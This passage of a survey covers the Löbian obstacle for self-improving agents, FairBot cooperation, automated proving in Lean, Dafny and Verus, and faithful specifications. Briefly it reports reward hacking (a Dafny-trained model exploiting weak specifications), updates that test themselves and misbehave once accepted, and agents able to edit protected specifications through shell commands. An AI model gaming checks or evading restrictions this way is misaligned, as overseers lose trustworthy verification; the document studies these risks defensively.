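An agent that adopted "whatever T proves is true" as a general rule would have line 5 for every φ and could then prove every φ, including 0 = 1. A consistent agent can therefore prove □φ → φ only when it can already prove φ.

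*Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) illustrates the problem using the example of an agent that builds an assistant to prove theorems in the agent's own theory, T. The assistant reports that it has proved φ, the condition for taking some action. The agent knows that the assistant reasons correctly in T, but it cannot infer φ from this. It has to fetch the proof and check every line, although it knows how the check will turn out. If the proof is too long to check, the agent can never act on it.

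The nine lines apply to any operator that satisfies the three rules, including "the agent knows". Standard logics of knowledge have Kφ → φ as an axiom for every φ. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that both these logics and KD45, a standard logic of belief, become inconsistent once the language contains self-referential sentences. The propositional logic that described what the owner knows avoids the inconsistency because it has no sentence like ψ.

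### Stronger theories and shorter chains

The theory T + Con(T) proves Con(T), so an agent that reasons in it can prove that a successor whose rule uses T is safe. This can be extended to a sequence of theories, each of which adds the consistency of the one below. *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning* (Kumar and Fallenstein, 2017) calls this approach *descending trust*. An agent at level 100 can install one at level 99, and so on down to level 0. Each successor reasons in a weaker theory than its predecessor, and the agent at level 0 can no longer justify a successor of the same kind.

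Turing and Feferman studied ladders of theories that continue through the infinite ordinals. An agent at the first infinite step could choose any finite step for its successor, so the number of generations would not need a limit fixed in advance. But every descending sequence of ordinals is finite, so the chain of successors still ends.

The foundations compared so far stand at different heights:

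| Foundation | Can prove the consistency of |
|---|---|
| Higher-order logic | Peano arithmetic; higher-order logic without its axiom of infinity |
| ZFC (standard set theory) | higher-order logic; any finite list of ZFC's own axioms |
| Lean's type theory | ZFC, even with any fixed finite number of inaccessible cardinals |

An *inaccessible cardinal* is a size so large that the sets below it form a model of ZFC. If ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove that one exists.

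*Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, by Kumar, Arthan and colleagues, gives a meaning to higher-order logic using only Zermelo's original axioms for sets. ZFC adds the axiom of replacement, which lets us collect all the sets used in that meaning into a single set and so prove higher-order logic consistent. Carneiro's *The Type Theory of Lean* (2019) proves Lean consistent from ZFC plus the assumption, for each number n, that there are n inaccessible cardinals. Conversely, Lean's universes are large enough to contain models of ZFC with any fixed number of these cardinals.

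An agent that reasons in Lean can therefore justify a successor that reasons in higher-order logic, but not one that uses all of Lean. The table's entry about finite lists does not remove this limit, even though every proof uses only finitely many axioms. ZFC can prove the consistency of any particular finite list of its axioms, as *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) mentions, but not the general statement that every finite list is consistent. The agent needs the general statement to trust proofs that it has not yet seen.

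### A model of higher-order logic inside HOL4

Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, found a way for successors to keep the same theory. They used two copies of higher-order logic in the proof assistant HOL4. They proved their theorems in the outer copy, and the inner copy is deeply embedded in it.

Kumar and colleagues had already proved that every formula provable in inner HOL is true in all its models. Fallenstein and Kumar needed one particular model, in which each inner formula means the same as its outer counterpart. They build this model inside a type μ by mapping the objects of other types to elements of μ. About 1,800 lines of code then generate a proof, for each formula φ, that the inner and outer meanings agree. If inner HOL proves φ, then φ is true in this model and therefore holds outside it:

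```
( μ is strongly inaccessible  ∧  individuals ≺ μ )
      →  ( inner HOL proves φ  →  φ )
```

Here ≺ means "is smaller than", and φ must not mention μ. *Strongly inaccessible* means that μ is uncountable, larger than the power set of any smaller set, and not a union of fewer than μ sets that are each smaller than μ. The theorem holds even if φ is false, in which case it implies that inner HOL does not prove φ. MIRI, the research institute where Fallenstein worked, reports in its summary *New paper* that the main unforeseen difficulty came from polymorphism, which lets one formula apply to many types.

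This result is consistent with Löb's theorem because outer HOL cannot prove the assumption about μ. But a proof in inner HOL cannot use that assumption. For a successor to assume one inaccessible type, its predecessor must assume two, so the problem of descending trust remains.

### Model polymorphism

To avoid the descent, Fallenstein and Kumar make the number of inaccessible types a variable. Let LCA t mean that μ is at the top of a chain of t strongly inaccessible sizes, each larger than the last. (LCA 0 means only that the individuals fit inside μ.) Let Safe t v mean that program v and the successors it permits stay safe for t replacements. An agent may install v only with a proof of

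```
∀t ( LCA t  →  Safe t v )
```

The reflection principle turns such a proof into ∀t (LCA (t+1) → Safe t v), so it costs one extra inaccessible size. An agent v₀ that follows this rule can nevertheless prove that it satisfies the rule itself:

1. For t = 0, it proves that its program is safe before any replacement.
2. For t + 1, assume LCA (t+1). Any v that v₀ installs comes with the required proof, so reflection gives Safe t v. One replacement followed by t more makes t + 1, so Safe (t+1) v₀ holds.

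The extra size used in reflection matches the replacement that has just happened, so any number of generations can use the same logic and rule.

Each agent still proves only a conditional result. To conclude that v₀ stays safe forever, someone has to accept LCA t for every t, which neither higher-order logic nor ZFC can prove. Fallenstein and Kumar note that the assumption holds in a model built from a Mahlo cardinal, a still larger kind of infinity that set theorists often assume. Their assumption also goes somewhat beyond Lean, since it requires a single type larger than infinitely many inaccessible sizes.

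The ordering property could be proven using only consistency statements, without assuming inaccessible cardinals. Let C(0) be a trivial truth, let C(t+1) mean that T together with C(t) is consistent, and let C replace LCA. If a program with the required proof violated the ordering property within t replacements, T could prove that the violation occurred and so refute C(t), contradicting C(t+1). The stronger assumption gives reflection for every formula that does not mention μ, including those that no finite run could refute.

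In a 2017 talk, Fallenstein and Kumar described an unfinished attempt to build an agent in Botworld, a grid world where robots can inspect, program and destroy one another. An untrusted "suggester" in the agent proposes a command together with a proof that it is no worse than a default. A simple "verifier" checks the proof and issues the default if the proof fails. They had formalised Botworld and designed the agent, but the agent's correctness proof and the model-polymorphism library were incomplete. The running time of their reflection code also grew faster than the number of definitions, and the suggester's proofs had to include a whole copy of Botworld. They estimated that the project needed another four person-years of work, on top of more than 25 already spent on the underlying tools.

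### Weaver's alternative

Weaver keeps the theory's strength the same and changes the condition under which an agent may act. He adds a predicate for "φ is *assertible*", written ⊞φ here, which means that φ has a perfect rational justification. His axioms include φ → ⊞φ but not ⊞φ → φ. He also gives up the law of excluded middle for formulas that contain ⊞, because otherwise a sentence that denies its own assertibility could be used to prove ⊞(0 = 1).

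The extended system proves that all its own theorems are assertible, so it proves □φ → ⊞φ for every φ. The proof shows that every axiom is assertible and that the inference rule preserves assertibility. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the system has no general way to infer φ from ⊞φ. Weaver also proves that if the original axioms are true, the system proves neither φ nor ⊞φ for any false arithmetical sentence φ.

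Weaver then adds a rule for action: if φ permits an action, so does ⊞φ. The agent can now act on its assistant's report without checking the proof. For each number n, T can prove that n does not code a proof of 0 = 1, and T also proves that it can do this for every n, but it cannot conclude that no number codes such a proof. In Weaver's system, that conclusion is at least assertible, so the rule lets the agent act on it.

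This works for an assistant that only proves theorems. A successor that acts is a harder case, because the agent must approve all of the successor's judgements in advance. Weaver's solution introduces constants κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, … with κᵢ = κᵢ₊₁ + 1. Agent i takes an action if it can prove that the action makes its goal assertible κᵢ times over (⊞⊞…⊞ goal). Installing a successor adds one ⊞, which makes up for the successor's smaller constant.

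Ordinary numbers cannot decrease for ever, so the constants have no definite values. The axioms about the constants are consistent only because any finite set of those axioms has an ordinary interpretation. Weaver calls the solution nonstandard and doubts that the problem as posed has a standard one.

Both remedies use a counter that decreases with each replacement. In model polymorphism the counter ranges over ordinary numbers, and the agent proves that its successor is safe if enough large types exist. Weaver's remedy needs no large types, but his agents prove only that success is assertible, and he assumes that his theorems carry over to the system with the constants. Model polymorphism seems the better choice because an owner can at least examine its assumption about large types before the first agent runs.

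A third option is to require a weaker guarantee. As Fallenstein and Kumar describe, the theorem prover Milawa accepts a new version of its proof checker if given a proof that the new version can prove only what the old one could. This requires no proof of consistency. A successor may find or check proofs faster, but it cannot use a stronger theory.

### FairBot: Löb's theorem as an aid to cooperation

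Löb's theorem can also help agents that read each other's source code. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players cooperates (C) or defects (D). *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) uses a version in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. A player therefore always gets more by defecting, whatever the other does.

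If a program cooperates only with exact copies of itself, changing a comment in one copy ends the cooperation. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies *FairBot*, which cooperates if Peano arithmetic proves that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. If Peano arithmetic proves only truths, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

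When two FairBots meet, each seems to wait for the other. To see what happens, let A be "the first FairBot cooperates" and B "the second FairBot cooperates":

```
1.  □A → B                       the second FairBot's code
2.  □B → A                       the first FairBot's code
3.  (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B)          from 1 and 2
4.  □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B)         a proof of both proves each
5.  □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B)           from 3 and 4
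6.  A ∧ B                        from 5, by Löb's theorem
```

Both agents cooperate, even if they are written in different programming languages. They need the formula in line 5 for only one sentence, whereas the successor problem required it for every sentence. The formula for that one sentence follows from the agents' code, because a proof of cooperation makes them cooperate.

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates and that a player could exploit without penalty. *PrudentBot* therefore also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against DefectBot, which always defects. For this second proof it uses PA+1, Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. It needs the extra axiom because FairBot defects against DefectBot only if there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates, and Peano arithmetic cannot prove that a false sentence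 has no proof.

Barasz and colleagues call such programs *modal agents*. Their choices depend only on which statements about their opponents' choices are provable, so one can describe them in *provability logic*, which has propositions, "and", "or", "not" and □, but no quantifiers. An algorithm can then work out what any two modal agents do. It evaluates both programs at levels 0, 1, 2 and so on, and counts □φ as true at a level if φ is true at every lower level, so every □φ is true at level 0. The choices eventually stop changing, and the agents actually make the choices reached at that point.

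| Player and opponent | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against FairBot | C | C | C |
| FairBot against DefectBot | C | D | D |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | C | C | D |
| PrudentBot against FairBot | C | C | C |

This result covers only programs that have such a description, so it does not contradict Rice's theorem. It also does not cover the succession property, which is about every program that the agent might install, because provability logic cannot quantify over programs.

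An actual program has to stop searching for proofs at some length k. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length and used it to show that bounded FairBots cooperate if k is large enough. Levine lists how large k must be for a specific proof system as an open problem.

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, fixed such a system and formalised the bounded theory in Lean. They also worked out what happens when a bounded FairBot meets CupodBot, which cooperates *unless* it finds a proof that its opponent defects. Swapping C and D everywhere turns one program into the other and each proof into another of the same length, so the two programs must make opposite choices. Since FairBot never cooperates with a defector, it must be the one that defects, while CupodBot cooperates, for every k.

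### Do these results matter for agents that do not act on proofs?

Real agents rarely justify a replacement with a proof. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov et al., 2026) describes current systems in which a test suite, a reward model or an automated reviewer decides whether to accept an update. One could conclude that Löb's theorem is a problem only for hypothetical agents. The discussion around *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, a post that disputes whether the obstacle is genuine, raises the related idea that an agent might trust its logic without adding that trust as an axiom. One reply is that the trust must then affect the agent's decisions in some other way, which the post would have to explain.

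Self-reference also limits tests. Moser and colleagues prove that no program that always halts can accept every real improvement and reject everything else, because a candidate can run the test on itself and then behave badly if accepted and well if rejected. Adding randomness to the test does not help. A proof checker avoids this problem only by rejecting some good programs. With limited running time and a finite list of candidates, a test can find improvements as measured by a bounded score, but Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which that score always rises while the true score always falls.

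Kumar and Fallenstein treat formal logic as a model of abstract reasoning. Researchers who work on the obstacle do not claim that agents will run on Peano arithmetic. An agent cannot predict each action of a more capable successor, so it has to rely on general facts about how the successor decides, and logic is a precise setting for studying this kind of reasoning. The argument for proof is strongest when there are many replacements. If each one has a 1 in 1,000 chance of introducing a fault, the chance that 1,000 of them introduce none is about 37%.

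The idealisation still limits what the theorems establish. Barasz and colleagues say their results show that this kind of cooperation is possible, not that it is practical, and they call the perfectly reliable exchange of source code an artificial feature. Duclaux and colleagues show that this feature matters, because a defector can exploit a bounded FairBot that has only a probabilistic belief about which program it faces.

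Less strict forms of reasoning may avoid the obstacle. Levine describes logical induction, which assigns probabilities to sentences before anyone has proved or refuted them. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* considers estimators that revise their conclusions as they receive new arguments, and finds it plausible that such an estimator could trust itself, since Löb's theorem does not seem to apply. This has not been tested because no such estimator exists yet.

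For the office agent, a simpler solution is to keep the guard outside the part of the system that the agent can rewrite. A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators*, a post about this line of research, asks whether a system could work this way, with some top level held fixed while everything below it improves. The theorem from higher-order logic would then already cover every successor, because it holds for every function g inside the guard. The owner would need no proofs from the successors, but the agent could never improve the guard, even if the guard turned out to be faulty.

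## How much of the proving a machine can do in each framework

If an agent must prove that a successor is safe before installing it, the agent can improve no faster than it finds proofs. Owners who want a new proof after each change to the office agent's code face the same limit. The choice of logic partly determines how much of this work a machine can do, because each kind of proving software works better with some logics than with others.

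### Solvers and provers

Model checkers run without human guidance because they search every state of a finite model. They work for temporal logics and ATL, and also for bounded action theories, which an algorithm can reduce to finite systems.

To prove a claim with a *SAT solver*, one asks it for truth values that make the claim's negation true. In the proof of the ordering property by induction, the step for `send` comes down to whether three statements can be true together:

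```
1.  ¬Blocked ∨ Flag      the invariant: if the agent is blocked, the flag is up
2.  ¬Flag                the guard let the message through
3.  Blocked              the message is a breach
```

Line 3 makes Blocked true, so line 1 makes Flag true, which contradicts line 2. The solver returns "unsatisfiable", which proves the step.

An *SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver*, such as Z3 or cvc5, adds procedures for numbers and data structures to a SAT solver. Suppose the agent has a budget of 100 euros, and the solver must decide whether spent ≤ 60, cost ≤ 40 and spent + cost > 100 can all hold. Its SAT part treats each comparison as an unknown truth value, and its arithmetic part determines that the three can't all be true.

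Dafny, a programming language, and Verus, an extension of Rust, rely on SMT solvers. The programmer writes preconditions, postconditions and invariants, and the tool turns each claim to be proved into an SMT query. The programmer usually has to find the invariant. Without line 1 above, the solver would return Blocked = true and Flag = false, the unreachable state that made the first attempt at the induction fail. SMT solvers are strongest on formulas without quantifiers, but they also handle many first-order questions, including the questions about the initial situation that regression leaves.

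Proof assistants can pass part of their work to automated provers. Isabelle's Sledgehammer picks library lemmas that look relevant, translates them and the goal into a simpler logic, and runs external provers. If one succeeds, Isabelle rebuilds the proof so that its own kernel can check it. *LEAN-SMT* (Mohamed, Mascarenhas and colleagues, 2025) provides the solver part of such a tool for Lean. It reduces a goal to first-order logic, sends its negation to the solver cvc5, and turns each step of cvc5's proof into a Lean proof.

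The reduction does not work for every goal, because dependent types can express more than first-order logic. Even a successful translation can change a goal's meaning. In the logic SMT solvers use, every type has at least one element, so "some outside recipient exists" is automatically true if outside recipients have their own type. In Lean that type may be empty. Lean-SMT therefore rejects any step that needs an element unless Lean can establish that one exists.

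Lean-SMT produced proofs that Lean accepted for 2,866 of 5,000 problems generated by Sledgehammer, compared with 2,180 for Sledgehammer with the solver veriT. Mohamed and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to Lean-SMT's solver, cvc5, being better than veriT. The problems were already in SMT form, so the test gives little evidence of how often the reduction from dependent types succeeds.

More expressive logics used to be harder to automate because they leave more to guess. In higher-order logic, this can include whole properties, such as invariants. People had to supply these guesses, which took a lot of work. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, reports that published projects often needed three to ten lines of proof per line of code. An LLM can make such guesses in any logic, and a wrong guess only wastes time, because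 the kernel rejects invalid proofs.

### Dafny, Verus and Lean in 2025

In *vericoding*, an LLM writes a program and a proof that the program meets a formal specification. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested nine LLMs on thousands of these tasks in three languages. Each LLM had five attempts per task (ten on the hardest set) and saw the error messages from its previous attempt.

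| Language | Tasks | Solved by at least one LLM | Solved by the best single LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 2,334 | 82.2% | 67.5% |
| Verus | 2,166 | 44.3% | 30.9% |
| Lean | 2,361 | 26.8% | 17.9% |

Dependent types don't explain all the differences in the table. Dafny and Verus share the advantage of an SMT solver that fills in most of the small steps, yet their results differ by 38 percentage points. Bursuc and colleagues suggest that Verus is harder partly because its programs use machine integers, which can overflow, while Dafny's integers have no upper limit.

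The task sets also differ. LLMs translated many of the specifications from one language to another, and some translations changed the task. About a quarter of the Lean tasks used a feature so new that the LLMs solved only 7.6% of them. Without these tasks, Lean's figure would be about 33%. Bursuc and colleagues think Lean's low score probably stems mostly from training, because the Lean in the LLMs' training data was mainly mathematics. They add that people who write Lean see the state of the proof constantly, whereas the LLMs received it five times.

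### What changed in 2026

*Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) reran 423 of the Lean tasks. In nearly the original set-up, with reasoning switched off, the newer model GPT-5.4 solved 24.6% of them. When Yao let it reason, see its earlier attempts and search Lean's mathematical library, mathlib, it solved 60.3% within ten calls to the model and 95.0% within fifty.

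The tasks come from three sets that also exist in Dafny and Verus. The 2025 columns count a task as solved if any of the nine LLMs solved it, and the last column is GPT-5.4 alone with fifty calls:

| Task set | Dafny, 2025 | Verus, 2025 | Lean, 2025 | Lean, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic on very large numbers (BigNum) | 48.4% | 4.8% | 12.9% | 87.1% |
| Memory safety and correctness (VerifiedCogen) | 95.9% | 77.9% | 44.2% | 96.5% |
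| Data structures and algorithms (Verina) | 87.3% | 46.8% | 25.4% | 96.3% |

Lean has caught up with Dafny's 2025 results on these tasks. Yao did not rerun Dafny or Verus, which would presumably also improve with more calls and better models, so the current gap between the languages is unknown. The choice of LLM still matters a great deal, since with the same fifty calls GPT-5.4-mini solved 57.0% and Gemini 3 Flash 38.1%.

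Most of these tasks take fewer than 100 lines of code, and larger or harder ones are still difficult to automate. *AxDafny* (2026), a system that writes verified Dafny programs for programming-contest problems, verified 28.0% of the hard ones. Tan built a Lean benchmark from a whole cryptography library and describes the first results as weak.

LLMs can also write long proofs in higher-order logic. *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (Kappelmann, Schäffeler et al., 2026) studies the algorithm that determines which type annotations Isabelle prints. Claude Opus 4.6 produced three Isabelle formalisations of the theory behind the algorithm. The researchers reviewed drafts and gave hints, but wrote no Isabelle code.

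A fair comparison of the logics would give one LLM the same tasks in Lean, Rocq and Isabelle. PutnamBench has versions of its university competition problems for all three. However, the PutnamBench score that Tan cites, nearly 88%, is for Seed-Prover 1.5, which works in Lean. That score doesn't separate the effect of the logic from the effects of the training data and tools.

Machine-written Lean proofs have become very long. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) describes a system called Gauss that wrote about 200,000 lines to verify the best ways of packing spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions. In August 2026, Claude proved Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines, with 29,500 intermediate theorems, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*. The proof took eleven days and is roughly six times the length of mathlib in 2025. Anthropic's *Formalizing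 Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that it uses only Lean's three standard axioms and has no gaps. Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post by a mathematician who had been formalising a more modern proof of the theorem, notes that it was the last open item on a 20-year-old list of 100 theorems to formalise. A September post on the blog Computational Complexity (2026) concludes that people no longer need to write Lean themselves.

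Nobody will read 13 million lines, so confidence in them depends on the software that checks them. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in Lean's stable versions up to 4.33.1 that made a very short, bogus proof of the same theorem appear to have been checked. A newer version fixes the bug.

### Verified checkers for untrusted solvers

SMT-based tools require more trust than proof assistants. Verus accepts a program if Z3 returns "unsatisfiable" for every query. When Z3 returns "satisfiable", it can supply values that anyone can check, but it provides nothing to inspect when it returns "unsatisfiable". An LLM rewarded for getting programs accepted might also learn to exploit bugs in the solver.

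*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) addresses this with *certificates*, which are proofs that a solver writes out for a separate program to check. For the three lines about `send`, the certificate would need one step, "contradiction, from lines 3, 1 and 2". The checker follows these line references without searching, so it can be much simpler than the solver.

AI agents, mostly running Claude Opus 5.5, wrote all the code and proofs:

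1. They defined in Isabelle/HOL what a correct certificate is, and proved that the solver's answer is right whenever the checker accepts one.
2. Isabelle exported a slow reference checker from these definitions.
3. Other agents wrote a faster checker in Rust and verified it with Verus.
4. Because Verus itself depends on Z3, the checkers also had to certify every answer from Z3 that Verus had used to verify them.

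A person reviewed the specifications but not the code or proofs. The system then blocked the agents writing the checkers from editing the specifications.

The checkers certified all 3,726 queries from 20 Verus programs, in about the time Verus itself took. Three of the programs were the fast checkers and the other 17 were Philipp's own small examples, so the result does not show how much of other people's Verus code the method covers. Two checkers also accepted 15,662 of 15,693 results from clingo, a solver for Answer Set Programming. Ji translates finite action theories into this notation.

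Philipp found bugs in five solvers and three existing proof checkers. For example, clasp, the search engine inside clingo, reported that a program had no solution when it had two. If a solution represents a forbidden run, such a bug makes an unsafe agent look safe.

The agents' own tests were not a reliable sign of correctness. One component's tests all passed in every round of review, but four of its six reviews found serious errors. In a later trial with planted defects, the verified checkers rejected every false certificate, but the ordinary scripts that enforced the agents' restrictions had six gaps. For example, an agent could change a protected specification through shell commands. Philipp closed the gaps, but the fixes cover only the attacks he tried.

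Users still have to trust Isabelle's kernel, the compilers, the first stages of Verus's translation and the specifications. But the work weakens an old argument against SMT solvers, because for the queries it covers, users get the solvers' automation without having to trust their answers.

### Is expressiveness now nearly free?

If an LLM can prove things in Lean about as easily as in Dafny, one could use the most expressive logic for everything. Finding proofs certainly takes less effort than it used to. GPT-5.4 needed an average of 52,000 tokens per task to reach 95.0%, and such a model could probably now find a proof like the one for the ordering property without much difficulty in any of the four foundations.

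The user still learns very little from a failed search, however. GPT-5.4 had solved 20 of the 62 BigNum tasks after twenty calls, and it solved another 34 in the next thirty, so failure after twenty calls did not show that a task was impossible. The last eight may be impossible or merely hard. A model checker with enough memory would settle a question about a finite model either way. Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that settles every question about every program, so better LLMs will not provide one.

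LLMs can look for counterexamples too. For an office agent whose guard ignores the flag, an LLM could propose a run that breaks the ordering property, and Lean could confirm the breach by computation. But the LLM may miss such a run even when one exists. A counterexample to the response property is harder to confirm, because it is an infinite run and needs its own proof.

A better prover also doesn't help if the statement is wrong or incomplete. *AxDafny* verified 52 of 100 medium problems, but only 6 of the programs passed the original tests, and 44 ran out of time. Their specifications did not limit the running time. Strong provers can make the problem worse. Tan trained a model in Dafny by rewarding each verified program, and its success rate rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, partly because it learned to exploit weak specifications. After Tan removed faulty tasks and let the model revise its attempts,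 training raised the rate from 9.7% to 31.1%.

It therefore still makes sense to run a model checker on a small version of the office agent before asking an LLM to prove the general theorem. If the guard is faulty, the model checker will probably find the fault within seconds, while the LLM could spend a long time trying to prove a false theorem.

| Foundation | Main tools | What is automatic | What a failed attempt tells the user |
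|---|---|---|---|
| Situation calculus | regression; SMT solvers and first-order provers; answer-set solvers and plan validators for finite cases | reducing a question about a given history to one about the start; checking bounded theories, in principle | a validator names the action that fails; an SMT solver may return a state that breaks the induction step, though perhaps no run reaches it; a timeout tells nothing |
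| Temporal logics, including ATL | model checkers such as nuXmv and MCMAS; monitors | the whole answer, if the model is finite and small enough | for LTL, a run that violates the formula; for ATL, the states from which the player cannot win; nothing if memory runs out |
| Higher-order logic | Isabelle/HOL with Sledgehammer and Nitpick; LLMs | checking proofs; many first-order steps; often whole proofs by LLMs, without a guarantee | sometimes a small counterexample from Nitpick; otherwise only which steps remain unproved |
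| Dependent type theory | Lean with Lean-SMT; Rocq; LLMs | type checking; some first-order steps; often whole proofs by LLMs, without a guarantee | a type error shows where evidence is missing, but not whether that evidence exists |

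## Whether the formula says what was meant

A prover or model checker works on a formula, but the owner states the requirement in English, and no proof covers the translation. Suppose the owner says, "Once you've opened anything confidential, write to nobody outside until I've approved." The translator, whether a person or an LLM, must decide whether "until" means that an approval has to come eventually, whether any approval is enough, and what counts as opening a file. Different answers give different formulas, and an agent may be proven to satisfy one that the owner didn't mean.

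### Three slips on the office agent

The English word "until" suggests the operator U:

```
G (readconf → (¬sendout U approve))
```

Unlike W, U requires that approval eventually comes, so a model checker rejects the guarded agent and returns a run in which the agent reads the salary file and then idles forever. Nothing leaves the office in that run, so the owner can see that the fault is in the formula. But if the model includes the fairness assumption GF approve, U and W are equivalent on every run and the check passes. The mistake stays hidden until someone reuses the formula without the assumption.

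Another slip comes from reading an infinite-run formula on a finite run. According to *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (2020), LTL has exactly the same syntax for both kinds of run, so the formula itself does not indicate which its author had in mind. Take the response property with its assumption about the owner:

```
GF approve → G (request → F answer)
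```

On infinite runs, this formula requires the agent to answer if the owner keeps approving. But on a finite log, such as last week's, GF approve is false unless the log ends with an approval. The whole formula is then true even if the agent answered nothing.

A model checker does not expose this problem, because the formula is right for infinite runs. The two-step test log request(q), read(menu) does expose it, because the log passes when it should not. *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* (2024) uses a third verdict, "unknown", which avoids the problem.

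For the last slip, suppose the code that sets readconf looks for files labelled "confidential", but the office labels them "restricted". Then readconf is never true, so the ordering formula holds *vacuously* for every run, even without the guard, and the model checker finds no counterexample.

A vacuity check replaces one part of the formula at a time with "true" or "false", whichever makes the formula harder to satisfy. If the formula still holds, that part made no difference. With correct labels, the guarded agent violates all four altered versions of the ordering formula:

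| Replacement | Resulting formula | A run that violates it |
|---|---|---|
| (¬sendout W approve) by false | G ¬readconf | read(salaries) |
| ¬sendout by false | G (readconf → approve) | read(salaries) |
| approve by false | G (readconf → G ¬sendout) | read(salaries), approve(auditor), send(m, auditor) |
| readconf by true | G (¬sendout W approve) | approve(auditor), send(m, auditor) |

With the wrong label, G ¬readconf holds, and the check reports it. *LASA* (2025), which uses LLMs to write security properties for chips, cites a bound of only roughly one extra model-checking run for each part of the formula. Some warnings are false alarms, though. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) criticises one generalisation of the check because irrelevant changes to the model can alter its result.

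The same idea works on single test runs. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) flags a run as vacuous if the triggering event never occurs in it. For the office agent, one could also have a test agent read a dummy confidential file and try to write outside, to see whether the monitor reports a violation. *Bounded Loops* (2026) notes that vacuity checks are standard in commercial model checkers, but that the handwritten tests guarding most LLM agents have no equivalent.

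### How often people and LLMs get it wrong

People misread even small logics. In *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues surveyed students in three successive years of a logic course (90, 57 and 11 of them) and 29 researchers, most of whom worked in formal methods. The participants translated LTL into English and English into LTL, and in the later rounds they also judged whether runs satisfied formulas. Both groups made errors, and translating English into LTL produced the most. The project began when two members of the team heard a roboticist make a mistake in explaining LTL that nobody else in the audience seemed to notice.

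Dantas and colleagues call specification the bottleneck for LLMs, citing a result that only 24.8% to 34.2% of LLM translations into PDDL are correct. Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024) obtained these figures in *Planetarium* by asking LLMs to turn descriptions of planning problems into PDDL. They used an algorithm to test whether each result was equivalent to the correct problem, allowing for renamed objects and for facts that a goal leaves implicit. GPT-4o's output was grammatical in 96.1% of cases and solvable in 94.4%, but correct in only 24.8%. Output from a fine-tuned Gemma 2 model with 27 billion parameters was correct in 34.2%.

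Both LLMs date from 2024, and many of the errors were in notation. The LLMs kept adding object types that the given domain did not use.

*Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) used the same equivalence test on about 60 Planetarium problems per run. GPT-5.5 got 93% right, or 98% with a worked example, and Claude Opus 4.7 got all of them right. The models could revise their answers twice, but nearly all the correct answers came on the first attempt. The 24.8% figure is therefore badly out of date, at least for short descriptions written from templates.

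Informal wording need not be much harder to translate. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026), six LLMs translated goals written by video game testers, and each was correct more than 92% of the time.

Faithfulness is less certain for problems that involve time and quantities. Rosa and colleagues' automatic checks accepted at least 93% of the newer models' output on these problems, but only 7% to 25% matched the reference exactly. Output that doesn't match may still be faithful, because an exact match requires the same encoding, not just the same meaning. The checks included an LLM critic, whose verdicts are weak evidence of faithfulness. In a manual review of 24 outputs, the critic had rejected 8 of the 17 faithful ones and accepted 3 of the 7 unfaithful ones.

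For LTL, *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) reports that GPT-4o translated 8.3% of the test sentences correctly, and 14.7% when given five examples. The paper's own system translated 27.8% correctly, although 86.2% of its formulas were grammatical, satisfiable and non-trivial. At least 58% of its formulas therefore passed all three checks but mistranslated the sentence.

Newer LLMs do better here too. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) found near-perfect results on most of its requirements when the LLMs saw a few examples and had several attempts. They kept failing on a rule that only the person who started a call may talk and the others may only listen. Their formulas often covered the speaker or the listeners, but not both. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) found that LLMs succeed less often as the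 formula grows, as its temporal operators nest more deeply, and as its automaton gains states. The length of the English sentence had a less consistent effect.

### Lean statements that compile

Lean's type checker rejects many malformed statements, but a well-typed statement can still be the wrong one. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, took 227 statements from four university mathematics textbooks and had LLMs translate them into Lean without proving them. They counted a translation as faithful if it compiled and two LLM judges both gave it at least 9 out of 10. An agent built on GPT-5.2, with search tools and feedback from Lean, produced translations that compiled for 87.2% of the statements, but only 57.7% counted as faithful. Human reviewers examined all 67 translations that compiled but scored below 9 with at least one judge, and found 54 wrong and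 13 faithful.

Two of the errors show how a statement can go wrong without looking wrong:

- One translation was meant to require something of every loop in a region. The condition never used the loop, so it was always true. This is close to the vacuous ordering formula.
- Another said that a non-empty set of matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. Lean's library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero, so the set containing only the zero matrix is a counterexample.

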